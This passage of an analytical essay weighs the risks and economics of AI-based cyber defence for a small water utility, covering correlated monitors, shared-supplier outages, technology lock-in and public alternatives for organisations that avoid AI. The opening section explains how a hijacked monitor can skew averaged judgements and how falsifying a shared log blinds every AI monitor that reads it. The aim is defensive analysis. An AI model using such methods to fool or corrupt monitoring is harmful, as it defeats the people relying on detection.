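The variance matters because it determines how long detection takes. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the delay. The table applies it to monitors that check once a minute, starting with one monitor that takes 35 minutes on average to confirm an intrusion. The last column uses the correlation of 0.39 from the nine judges, which comes from another task, so only the pattern is informative.

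| Number of monitors | Delay if errors are independent | Delay if errors have a correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 5 | 7.4 minutes | 18.2 minutes |
| 100 | 0.8 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| Unlimited | 0.5 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

Going from one monitor to five is worth something even with correlated errors. Going from five to a hundred saves four minutes.

The theorem assumes that monitors built on the same model have correlated noise, that all monitors are equally good, and that their outputs are combined in a simple average. The paper's numbers are illustrative. A single hijacked monitor can shift the average by any amount. Taking the median guards against this as long as fewer than half the monitors are compromised, but it makes detection about 57% slower when errors are independent. Nagaraj and Lee note that the floor slows detection but doesn't make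 it impossible. Other attacks can't be detected however many monitors there are. For example, if every monitor counts the commands sent to the pumps and none reads what the commands do, an intruder can replace harmless commands with harmful ones at the same rate without being noticed.

Monitors that share a data source can fail together even if different developers made them. If five models read the same log, an intruder who falsifies it can make all of them fail. A pressure gauge on the water main is a poor intrusion detector, but editing the log does not change its reading.

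Nagaraj and Lee also model how attackers respond when more systems depend on one model. If the payoff from attacking the model grows with the number of dependent systems while the cost of attacking it stays the same, attackers put in more effort as that number rises. In their illustration, the chance of an attack on the shared model is 5% with 100 dependent systems and 50% with 1,000. An attacker who mainly wants to cause damage finds the shared model worth attacking once about five systems depend on it, while one who wants money waits until there are about 36. Past incidents, which mostly involve people who want money, may therefore be a poor guide to this risk.

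### Three hours in September

A model that everyone uses can also stop working. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed during the same few hours, which Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called unusual. Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026), citing Anthropic's status page, reports that the company began investigating at 13:26 UTC and closed the incident at 16:23. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) reports that OpenAI had problems between 14:43 and 16:55 and that Grok users complained for about two hours from 13:45. It also lists Google's Gemini among the affected services. On those times, the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok problems overlapped for about an hour.

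The companies have not published a cause for the outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or the result of a hidden dependency. Users of the first service to fail may have moved to the others and overloaded them, in which case the backup suppliers failed because so many people chose them as backups.

No security team appears to have reported missing an intrusion that afternoon. But the failure covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.1, the models it supplies to vetted defenders, and the interface through which other companies' products call its models. A security tool built on them would have stopped sorting alerts, while fixed rules on the utility's own machines would have kept running. The FBI has recorded intrusions with ARTEX that took less than three hours, and status pages are public, so an attacker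 who already had access to a network could have waited for such a failure and then acted.

Outages of this kind have become more common, though it is hard to say by how much. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, which measures internet services, of user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Days with more than ten times a service's usual number of complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The usual number was a median over the whole period, so a service that gains users quickly will pass the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it is no less reliable. Some of the increase is therefore probably due to user growth.

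Insurers could face many claims at once because three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all 1,000 depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers for now. An organisation that adopts AI defence under pressure from its insurer could therefore have a policy that doesn't cover the supplier's failure.

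### What a large supplier can see

Sharing a supplier also has an advantage, because a supplier that recognises an attack on one customer can block it at thousands of others. In the ConnectWise breach, each customer could see only a few odd sign-ins, but Microsoft could connect them to one group. CrowdStrike likewise sent out file 291 to give every customer the benefit of what it had learned about an attack technique. However, the fast channel that lets a large supplier protect its customers in this way also spreads its mistakes to them.

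To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 10,000 organisations face 20 new attack methods a year and share one supplier. Each time a method hits a customer, the supplier has a 10% chance of recognising it, after which it protects all its customers. Recognising a method therefore takes ten victims on average. Five suppliers that don't share information must each learn separately, which takes fifty victims. Each supplier's model also has a 1% chance a year of a failure that hits all its customers.

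| Arrangement | Organisations hit by new methods per year | Average number hit by shared failures per year | Chance that all 10,000 fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 200 | 100 | 1% |
| Five suppliers with separate models | 1,000 | 100 | Almost none |
| Five suppliers with separate models that share signals | 200 | 100 | Almost none |
| Five suppliers that use the same model | 1,000 | 100 | 1% |

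The third column is the same in every row. Splitting the market doesn't reduce the average harm from shared failures, because five suppliers together fail five times as often and each failure affects a fifth as many customers. On averages alone, one supplier is better than five that don't share their evidence.

If the average number of failures is the same, the case for supplier diversity depends on 10,000 failures in one day being much worse than 100 a year for a century. This seems true for water utilities, because a town that loses its computers can borrow staff and equipment from its neighbours unless they lost theirs the same morning. If attackers also prefer the largest target, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model, then 1% is too low an estimate of a single supplier's yearly risk, and the averages are no longer equal.

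Separate suppliers that share signals do best in the table, but each would have to give away evidence that helps it win customers. This is the same public-good problem that stops individual organisations from sharing. A buyer can end up in the last and worst arrangement without noticing, because security firms are building the same few developers' models into their own products. An industry with dozens of brands may therefore have only about three sets of blind spots. A utility that buys from a second firm for safety should first ask which model that firm uses.

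## Why adoption made under threat is hard to reverse

An organisation that has bought AI defence may later want to drop it because the supplier has raised its price, the tool has misfired too often or the attacks have eased. It may then face lock-in, where a technology stays in use because switching costs more than it gains, even if a better choice exists. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens, mostly using examples such as typewriters and railways, but a few of the best histories concern technologies that governments chose because they feared an enemy.

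### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) set out economists' standard model of lock-in, which covers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose A and B both replace some obsolete machine. Half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to the value of the technology they chose, because makers learn from use and trained staff become easier to find. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at the time.

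| A's lead over B, in adopters | Extra value of A to a buyer who prefers A | Extra value of A to a buyer who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 52 | 48 |

At first everyone buys the product they prefer. Once A leads by more than four buyers, its larger following outweighs the two points by which some buyers prefer B, so they buy A too and the lead can only grow. Until then, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, as in a coin-tossing game that ends when one player is five ahead. That takes 25 purchases on average, and there is a one in sixteen chance that the first five buyers settle it. In the version in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, each adopter adds only 0.1 points, so the lead has to exceed 20 and the contest lasts about 440 purchases on average.

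When technologies compete, knowing everyone's preferences doesn't help predict which will win. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Everyone will end up on one side, and a dog running into the road may determine which. Undoing the result is expensive. If technology A leads technology B by 100 adopters, a government that wants to revive B has to pay even people who prefer B more than 48 each.

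The buyers in Arthur's model must choose when their old equipment wears out, so they can't wait for the technologies to mature. An attack puts an organisation in much the same position. A bank that has just failed a stress test, or a utility whose neighbours lost control of their pumps last week, will buy what is on the market that month. Puffert credits the economic historian Paul David with the related point that lock-in may happen before anyone knows what the alternatives would have been worth.

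In Arthur's first version, neither technology is better than the other, so lock-in disappoints some buyers but wastes nothing overall. In his second version, buyers lock in the technology that turns out worse. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3, so every buyer picks A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

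The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people look ahead. The owner of a better product can sell it below cost until it catches on and recover the money later, so an inferior product should stay dominant only if replacing it costs more than it is worth. Puffert answers that buyers and sellers of new products often can't tell which will turn out better.

Their reply also holds only if someone owns B. The owners of AI defence are already offering large subsidies to win users, but nobody owns the practice of taking pump controllers off the internet, so nobody can pay utilities to start doing it and profit later. Even if this plainer approach were better in the long run, the market has no obvious way to support it through the early years.

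### What the keyboard dispute settled

David's own example, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), was the typewriter. At the start of the 1880s, American offices had barely 5,000 machines with the QWERTY layout. Rival machines had more sensible layouts, including one whose middle row held ten letters that were enough to spell over 70% of English words. Then touch typing appeared, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, which led more typists to learn QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on that layout.

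Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply by then, but typists couldn't cheaply change their habits, so the machines adapted to the people.

David also believed the industry had settled on the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis doubted those experiments and preferred tests that suggested retraining would never recover its cost. The ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future but objects to the stronger claim that markets get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. The dispute continues in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025), in which Galbraith and Kay blame David's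 article for entrenching two misconceptions.

The claim that the QWERTY standard was a costly mistake has therefore lost most of its support, but David's account of how the standard took hold has held up better. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but according to Puffert they showed no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. It remains plausible that people's skills can keep a standard in place after the technical reason for it has gone.

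David noticed that few employers wanted to pay for a typing skill that an employee could take to another firm, which is why the Navy, rather than an ordinary office, ran the retraining experiment. An employer who pays security analysts to stay good at working without AI faces the same problem.

### Submarines and power stations

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces a lock-in that began with a military need. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons. Cowan starts from the view that these reactors are inferior to other designs and attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy's early adoption of them.

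The Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine. The *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, and the first large American civilian station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of a naval design and opened in 1957. Gas-cooled reactors had looked likely to dominate in those years, according to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*, which attributes the choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold utilities complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to sell at a loss to win early customers, but these companies did so to extend a lead that light water already had.

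It is hard to prove that the world chose badly by settling on light-water reactors. Nobody knows how well gas-cooled reactors would work if they had received as much money and practice. France dropped its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, but Arthur's model predicts that decision whether light water was better or only further ahead. Canada has kept its heavy-water reactors, so light water's lead did not force every country to switch.

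It seems clear that the first customer's emergency shaped a product that other customers then bought for different purposes. A power station on land has no great need for a small reactor. The first large users of advanced AI defence were technology companies, a big bank and other organisations with their own security teams. A small utility would prefer a tool that two technicians can understand and overrule, and that works during an internet outage. Suppliers may never develop such a tool if the ones built for banks become the standard. This is an inference from one industry to another, and AI products change far faster than reactors.

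### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

People who believe a society can give up a powerful technology often cite Japan. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, wrote in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese stopped using firearms and went back to the sword for more than 200 years after 1637. The book appealed to readers who hoped the world might give up nuclear weapons too.

Japanese historians reject Perrin's account of guns disappearing from Japan. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their findings from local records. Villagers in part of one domain, the territory of a feudal lord, owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after the date by which Perrin says they had disappeared. In another domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. A mountain district of 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Most of these guns were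 for hunting and protecting crops from animals. The weapons decrees mainly restricted who could carry swords, to separate warriors from everyone else.

The shogunate, Japan's military government, held back gun technology by restricting production. The matchlock musket stayed dominant for over three centuries while Western armies moved on to newer guns, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, published by Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT). *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy (2021), quotes Alexander Astroth's argument that the government ended manufacturing and innovation deliberately, and that peace had not simply made guns irrelevant. But the lord of Sendai evaded the restrictions by secretly sending craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then setting up his own works, according to another MLIT text.

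Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them. It could do that while it faced little danger from abroad and the shogunate kept the domains from fighting one another. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, and in the 1860s the shogunate and several domains hurried to import Western rifles. This timing is consistent with the idea that restraint depends on the absence of an outside threat, though one country's history can't prove it.

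Enomoto's account of why Japanese villagers seldom fought with the weapons they owned is more useful to an Abstainer than Perrin's legend. Before unification, villagers had to fend off outlaws and aggressive neighbours. Afterwards they could leave serious threats to the domain, and they feared severe punishment for private violence. The occupying Allies ordered wide civilian disarmament only after the Second World War, and by the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles and 384,000 hunting rifles. In both periods, people put away their weapons or gave them up after a stronger power had taken charge of security.

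### What competition lets a society refuse

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his general argument about cases like this "military–economic adaptationism". Communities choose technologies for many reasons, including religion, taste, politics and habit, but some choices make a community richer or better armed than its rivals. Communities that fall behind may lose wars, markets or influence, or copy the leaders to avoid losing them. Over a long enough period, the technologies in use will therefore tend to be the competitive ones, even if people would have preferred others.

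Dafoe's argument depends on the scale at which we look at history. A historian who follows one town for ten years will see people arguing, improvising and refusing things, while someone who compares all the world's states over two centuries will see most of them end up with railways, electricity and modern armies. Dafoe can therefore accept detailed studies that show people shaping technology and still hold that competition limits the range of outcomes.

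In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that governments adopt technology faster to avoid attack or coercion. Looking at about 200 years of technology adoption, they found that countries took up new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, a condition they associate with stronger competition.

Critics worry that hindsight distorts this kind of reasoning. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. The historical record is also skewed, because people remember the weapons that spread and forget expensive ones that armies bought in a panic and then scrapped.

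Another objection is that organisations compete on results, and several tools may produce the same result. In the Saturday-night intrusion, a fixed rule that cuts off the contractor's account after one minute works as well as a model that does so. Competition would then put organisations with slow defences at a disadvantage, whether or not they use AI. This objection weakens as attackers become less predictable, because fixed rules catch fewer of them.

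People also decide how fierce the competition is. The shogunate suppressed fighting between domains, and most states have joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme, much as the Sendai domain built its gun works, so agreements to abstain need a way to detect cheating.

The mechanism is weaker for the water utility than for a state. No rival utility will conquer it or take its customers, and a badly defended utility usually stays in business after a breach. The pressure on its board comes from insurers, contractors and regulators, who, unlike an invading army, can choose to accept other proof of safety.

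### What would hold the utility to its AI

The effect on people's skills is the best documented reason AI defence might be hard to abandon, though the studies come from other occupations. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in workload or patients may explain some of the fall. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, and those who worked without one scored 67%. Anthropic sells such assistants, so it had no commercial reason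 to want that result.

The Polish study concerns experts who may have lost a skill, and the trial concerns people who learned less to begin with. A utility could suffer from both, since its experienced technician gets out of practice and her replacement never learns to sort alerts by hand. In the Saturday-night intrusion, she closed the connection 130 minutes after the alert, with 25 minutes to spare. If the utility dropped AI after she had relied on it for two years, and sorting the alert then took her 70 minutes instead of 40, she would be five minutes too late. The utility would fail to stop an intruder it could have stopped before it adopted AI. The 70 minutes is an invented figure, but the Polish result makes a loss of that kind plausible.

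Accumulated data and working habits also make it hard for customers to change supplier. There is good evidence of this for cloud computing generally. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change supplier in a year, partly because of technical and commercial barriers, although some customers stay because they are satisfied. Applying this to AI defence is an inference. The model may be fairly easy to replace, since several companies sell good ones and some publish theirs. An organisation would find it harder to move its alert history, its connections to each machine, its list of exceptions for the night shift and the procedures it wrote for one product's interface.

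Suppose moving all this to a new supplier would cost the utility $40,000, and the utility plans three years ahead. Its current supplier can then charge about $13,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching becomes worthwhile. Each exception the technicians add makes moving more expensive, which lets the supplier charge a little more.

Third, the organisation may grow to depend on AI's capacity. If the utility's monitoring raises 100 alerts a day and each takes five minutes, checking them by hand takes one person a little over eight hours. With AI checking them, the utility might add sensors and connections until it has 400 alerts a day. Going back would then need more than four people, or a smaller network. This is also an inference, and water utilities may be among the last to become this dependent. During the July 2026 attacks, staff at some plants took over and ran them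 by hand. That remains possible as long as plants keep the manual controls and train new staff to use them before the people who know them retire.

The evidence about attackers is much more direct. Attackers keep the tools they have, as the spread of ARTEX after its withdrawal showed, so an organisation that gives up AI defence won't return to the threats it faced in 2024. But an organisation that never adopted AI defence faces the same attackers, so this explains the pressure to have AI better than the difficulty of giving it up. Some of attackers' adaptation even favours giving it up, because the effort they have put into hijacking or deceiving AI tools is wasted on an organisation that has none.

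Because of these costs, a temporary threat can have permanent effects. In the negligence example, AI defence cost $60,000 a year and prevented $40,000 of expected losses at a 4% yearly risk of a breach, or $100,000 at 10%. Suppose that installing it costs a further $30,000, or $10,000 a year over a three-year plan. The utility would not adopt it at a 4% risk, but would do so when a surge in attacks raised the risk to 10%.

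If the attacks subside and the risk returns to 4%, the tool again costs $20,000 a year more than it saves, so a utility that had never bought it would still decline. But a utility that already has it would have to spend $90,000 to leave, for retraining the technicians, rebuilding the fixed rules and paying extra help in the meantime. Saving $20,000 a year, it would need four and a half years to recover that, so a utility on a three-year plan keeps the tool. It would adopt the tool only if the risk rose above 7% and drop it only if the risk fell below 3%. Between those levels it keeps whatever it already has.

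The result depends heavily on the cost of leaving. If the technicians had kept in practice and the fixed rules still worked, leaving might cost $45,000 and pay for itself in 27 months, so the same board, with its three-year plan, would drop the tool.

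## Protecting organisations that do not use AI

An organisation that drops its AI tool or never buys one faces the same attackers as everyone else. Legislators, insurers, public agencies and software makers can reduce its risk without requiring it to buy AI. Some of their measures protect the organisation from lawsuits and others from intruders, but few protect its partners.

### Ohio's legal defence

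Ohio passed a law in 2018 that rewards businesses for good security without telling them what to buy. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business sued over a data breach has a defence if it can prove that it had a written cybersecurity programme, that it followed the programme, and that the programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour. The recognised frameworks include several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, as well as the controls of the Center for Internet Security and the international ISO 27000 family.

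The programme's proper scale depends on the business's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost and availability of security tools, so a firm with two technicians doesn't have to run a programme as extensive as a bank's.

A firm could almost certainly meet this standard today without AI, which the statute never mentions. NIST's main framework mostly lists results, such as monitoring networks for signs of attack, and leaves the choice of tool to the firm. The Center for Internet Security's controls are more specific and, above the basic level, include anti-malware software that detects malicious programs by their behaviour. Most such software uses learned models, so a firm that refuses all machine learning would do better to follow NIST, while one that refuses only the newer tools could follow either.

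Two provisions could still work against Abstainers. The first requires a programme to be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", and after the FBI's notices it is hard to argue that nobody anticipated a fast automated intrusion. A claimant could say that a programme that depends on waking a technician was not designed to stop such an intrusion. The second gives businesses a year to conform whenever a publisher revises its framework. If NIST added AI defence to its framework, Ohio's Abstainers could lose their safe harbour a year later without any vote in the Ohio legislature. In December 2025 NIST published a draft companion document that covers the use of AI in defence, but it did not change the framework itself.

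The defence is also narrow, because it applies only to tort claims (claims for harm outside a contract) over breaches of personal data. It might help the water utility if an intruder copied its billing records, but it would not help if the intruder stopped the pumps or the contractor sued for breach of contract. The law firm ZwillGen adds that conformity may be hard to prove, since some of the standards, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A firm can also write a sound programme, follow it and still be easy to break into. Nobody appears to have measured whether Ohio businesses have had fewer breaches since 2018.

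### Standards that set a result

An outcome-based standard requires a level of security without specifying the tool used to achieve it. A regulator might require a utility to cut off a stolen remote login within fifteen minutes of the first alert, at any hour, and to prove it in an unannounced test. In the Saturday-night example, a fixed rule would cut off the login in one minute and pass, while a technician with AI advice would take 90 minutes and fail. This standard would favour an Abstainer with a good rule over an adopter whose AI only advises.

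Whether a utility can go without AI depends on the pass mark. Suppose testers try 20 varied intrusions, of which a good set of fixed rules stops 16 and an AI defender stops 19. If the pass mark is 15, the utility can choose either. If it is 18, the regulator has in effect ordered the utility to buy AI, although the rule doesn't mention it. A regulator that wants to keep the choice open would have to check, each time it raised the mark, that somebody could still pass without AI. If nobody could, it would have to choose openly between accepting weaker security and requiring AI.

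American water utilities have no such standard to meet. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to Congress for its audit office, the GAO, Hinchman (2026) reported that efforts to improve the sector's cybersecurity are voluntary. The Environmental Protection Agency had also found significant limits on its legal power to close gaps at wastewater plants and small drinking water systems. An Abstainer is therefore free to go without AI, but it has no official test that it could show to an insurer or a court.

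### Proving equivalent protection to an insurer

An insurer could also protect organisations that do not use AI by accepting, in its contracts, any control that works as well as the one it asks for. Insurers don't generally require AI defence yet, so clauses that accept an equivalent to it are hypothetical. However, the payment card industry's data security standard has since 2022 let a business replace a prescribed control with one of its own, if the business documents its reasoning and an assessor tests the result.

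In the earlier example of the water utility, cutting the yearly risk of an intrusion from 5% to 3% saved the insurer $60,000 a year. The saving is the same whether the utility achieves this with AI or by closing its exposed connections. If a yearly test costs $10,000, the insurer can pay for it, offer a discount and still gain.

An insurer that collects $5,000 a year from a small firm won't spend $10,000 testing the firm's fixed rules. It will ask whether the firm has AI defence instead, because a yes-or-no question costs almost nothing. The card industry has the same problem. Businesses that assess themselves by questionnaire, which are mostly small, cannot use its flexible option. Small organisations, which are the most likely to need an exception, are therefore the least able to prove that they deserve one. Insurers could get round this by accepting evidence that somebody else has already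 paid for, such as the report of a free government scan.

### Free public defence in Britain

Governments can also defend an organisation directly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run a filtering service called Protective DNS for public bodies since 2017. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's name to get a numerical address. The service handles those lookups and doesn't return an address if the name belongs to a known attacker, so an infected computer can't find the server that sends it instructions. By 2021 the service was handling hundreds of billions of lookups a year.

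The organisation doesn't have to run any AI to benefit, and it can stop using the filter by changing a setting. But the filter's operator learns which sites the organisation's computers look up, so a board that dislikes having its data on other people's servers might object to this too. The filter also doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, or whose software connects to a numerical address without looking up a name.

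The NCSC closed two other free services on 31 March 2026. Web Check looked for weaknesses in an organisation's websites, and Mail Check looked for email settings that would let somebody forge its messages. Powar (2026), in *Active Cyber Defence*, writes that thousands of public sector organisations lost their view of those email settings overnight. He runs Red Sift, which sells a replacement. His firm's *A guide to NCSC Mail Check and Web Check changes* says that the NCSC is keeping Early Warning and DNS Check, which still send some alerts about weaknesses visible from outside.

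The closures follow the policy in the NCSC's *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*. The NCSC will provide services only where the market can't, and will look to hand over most successful new ones within three years. That makes sense for a large council that can buy a commercial scanner, but does little for a small one that can't afford one. An organisation that avoids AI on principle may have a further problem, because the commercial replacements may include AI features.

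### Free public defence in the United States

American services have shrunk faster. On 1 September 2026, Geller reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that CISA's regional staff would stop performing six kinds of free assessment, including those for ransomware readiness, incident handling and dependence on suppliers. CISA now directs operators to a self-assessment questionnaire, according to CADE's *CISA retires six cybersecurity assessment programmes for critical infrastructure*. The agency said it wanted to reduce duplication. It has also lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's budget for next year proposed cutting up to $707 million more, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

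It is hard to say how much protection was lost when the assessments ended. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who had been recommending them to organisations with small budgets. He is unhappy about the decision, but he points out that no public data shows how many operators used the assessments or what difference they made. He also doubts that regional staff could ever have reached some 50,000 small water utilities. Older versions of the free assessment software are still available, so the utility's two technicians could run the assessments on their own, but CISA no longer provides an adviser to explain the results.

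CISA's scanning service matters more to an Abstainer, and CISA was still promoting it to water utilities early in 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* (2026). According to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services*, the agency continuously checks an organisation's internet-facing addresses, sends it a weekly report, and alerts it when something urgent is found. Scanning usually starts within three working days of signing up. CISA says organisations typically reduce their "risk and exposure" by 40% in the first year. The figure is CISA's own, has no comparison group, and probably reflects what the scanner can see rather than how often intruders get in.

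CISA reported that about 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations had enrolled in its scanning service by August 2024. The United States has 53,000 community water systems, so even if every enrolled organisation had been a water system, the service would have reached fewer than one in six. The scanner also checks only fixed public addresses. If a vendor connected a pump controller through a mobile modem whose address changes, the scan could miss the most important device to find. Staff would have to inspect the utility's thirty stations in person to locate it.

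An Abstainer that relies on these services also depends on a supplier, whose budget is subject to politics. Hinchman reports that the government requested 42% less money for infrastructure assessments and related work in 2027, and about 65% less for the part of CISA that works with operators. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA began a yearlong review of its capabilities in October. *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* (Healey, 2026) argues that something better must replace the six assessments.

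Some of the replacement is coming from other programmes. Calderone mentions Project Watershed 250, which offers water utilities in Texas free assessments and simulated attacks and plans to expand nationally. *Research-Driven Resilience*, Corman's (2026) testimony to Congress, describes university-linked clinics that give free help, including penetration tests, in 29 states. Either could find the utility's weak points without the board having to run anything new.

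### Duties on software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages, puts more of the security work on companies that make software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and tell its users. These duties also cover products already on the market.

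The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must supply free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years, and keep a list of the product's software components. The heaviest fines reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

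These duties produce upstream fixes, which help Abstainers and adopters equally. Corman points out that many industrial controllers contain open-source libraries that nobody has mapped, so a flaw may stay in a controller long after the library's maintainers have repaired it. The component list addresses this problem. An American utility could also benefit, because a manufacturer that sells the same controller in Europe and America has little reason to limit the update to one market.

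This will take a long time to reach the pumps. The main duties don't cover products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them. If the utility's thirty controllers last 25 years and it replaces them at a steady rate, only 12 will fall under the new rules by the end of 2037. Somebody will also have to install the updates, and the PHP episode showed how dangerous the days after a release can be. There is no evidence yet of the Act's effect on breaches, since even its reporting duties took effect less than three months ago.

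Makers will also need good tools to find flaws in their products before attackers do. Corman told Congress in May that Project Glasswing's early access had included no makers of industrial control systems. A duty to repair controllers does less good if their makers get the strongest models later than browser makers do.

### Paying for open-source repair

The Act treats open-source projects lightly because fines would not make volunteers fix a library faster. Non-profit foundations that support these projects have reduced duties and face no fines. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This gives the maintainers some free labour, but most projects also need money.

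The need for funding became obvious in 2014, when researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted much of the world's web traffic. The project had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies then pledged millions of dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects. In 2022 the German government started its own fund, now called the Sovereign Tech Agency.

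A security audit covers only what its budget allows, with the tools available at the time, so a funder has to pay for another search when better models arrive. With the German fund's support, the security firm Quarkslab audited selected parts of PHP's code in 2024 and reported 27 findings, 17 of which had security implications. But PHP's two critical flaws of October 2026 were already in the code then, and they stayed there for two more years.

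Finding flaws has since come to cost less than fixing them. PHP's repairs were slow because few people understood the code well enough to write and check them. A fund that pays only for AI searches lengthens the maintainers' queue of unfixed flaws, and an attacker with a similar model might find any of them. A fund that wants to protect Abstainers should therefore pay mostly for maintainers' time. An Abstainer could also contribute a few hundred dollars a year towards the software behind its billing page, which might do as much for its safety as anything else it could buy at that price.

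### Warnings that work without an AI product

Bono argued that markets produce too little shared evidence of attacks. Large suppliers collect such evidence but use it to protect only their own customers. A public or non-profit body can instead send out warnings as plain lists and rules, which a firewall without AI can load even if the body used AI to compile them.

Water utilities have an information-sharing centre called WaterISAC. Corman reports that only about 420 of the 53,000 community water systems, or 0.8%, belong to it. In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. If they had picked 30 community systems at random, the chance that at least one was a member that could warn the rest would have been only 21%. The true chance may have been lower, since small utilities are probably less likely to join.

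Public funding for this kind of work has been unreliable. By the end of September 2025, CISA had stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments, and its network of intrusion sensors, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap*. The federal law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share such evidence lapsed that autumn. *Restoring America's Cyber Shield*, an opinion piece from the American think tank AEI, claimed that the lapse had stopped real-time warnings from private victims from reaching government defenders. Congress revived the law, but only until 30 September 2026, according to Corman.

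Shared lists also arrive late, as the FBI's list of ARTEX addresses did, and they can be wrong. If the contractor's address were listed by mistake, every utility that loads the list would lock the contractor out at once. A list should therefore go to a few members first, and its entries should expire.

Some attackers will persist however good the warnings are. Bono notes that a state with a strong interest in a target would respond to well-connected defenders by switching to simpler attacks that leave fewer traces. An Abstainer could cope with that better than most, because fixed rules and basic precautions work best against simple attacks.

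### When one organisation's refusal endangers others

Even if all of these measures work, the utility could still be the weak point through which an intruder reaches others. The board's decision to do without AI puts the contractor, the local hospital and 40,000 customers at risk, though they had no part in it. In interdependent security terms, that risk is an externality, and a critic can reasonably ask why other people should bear it.

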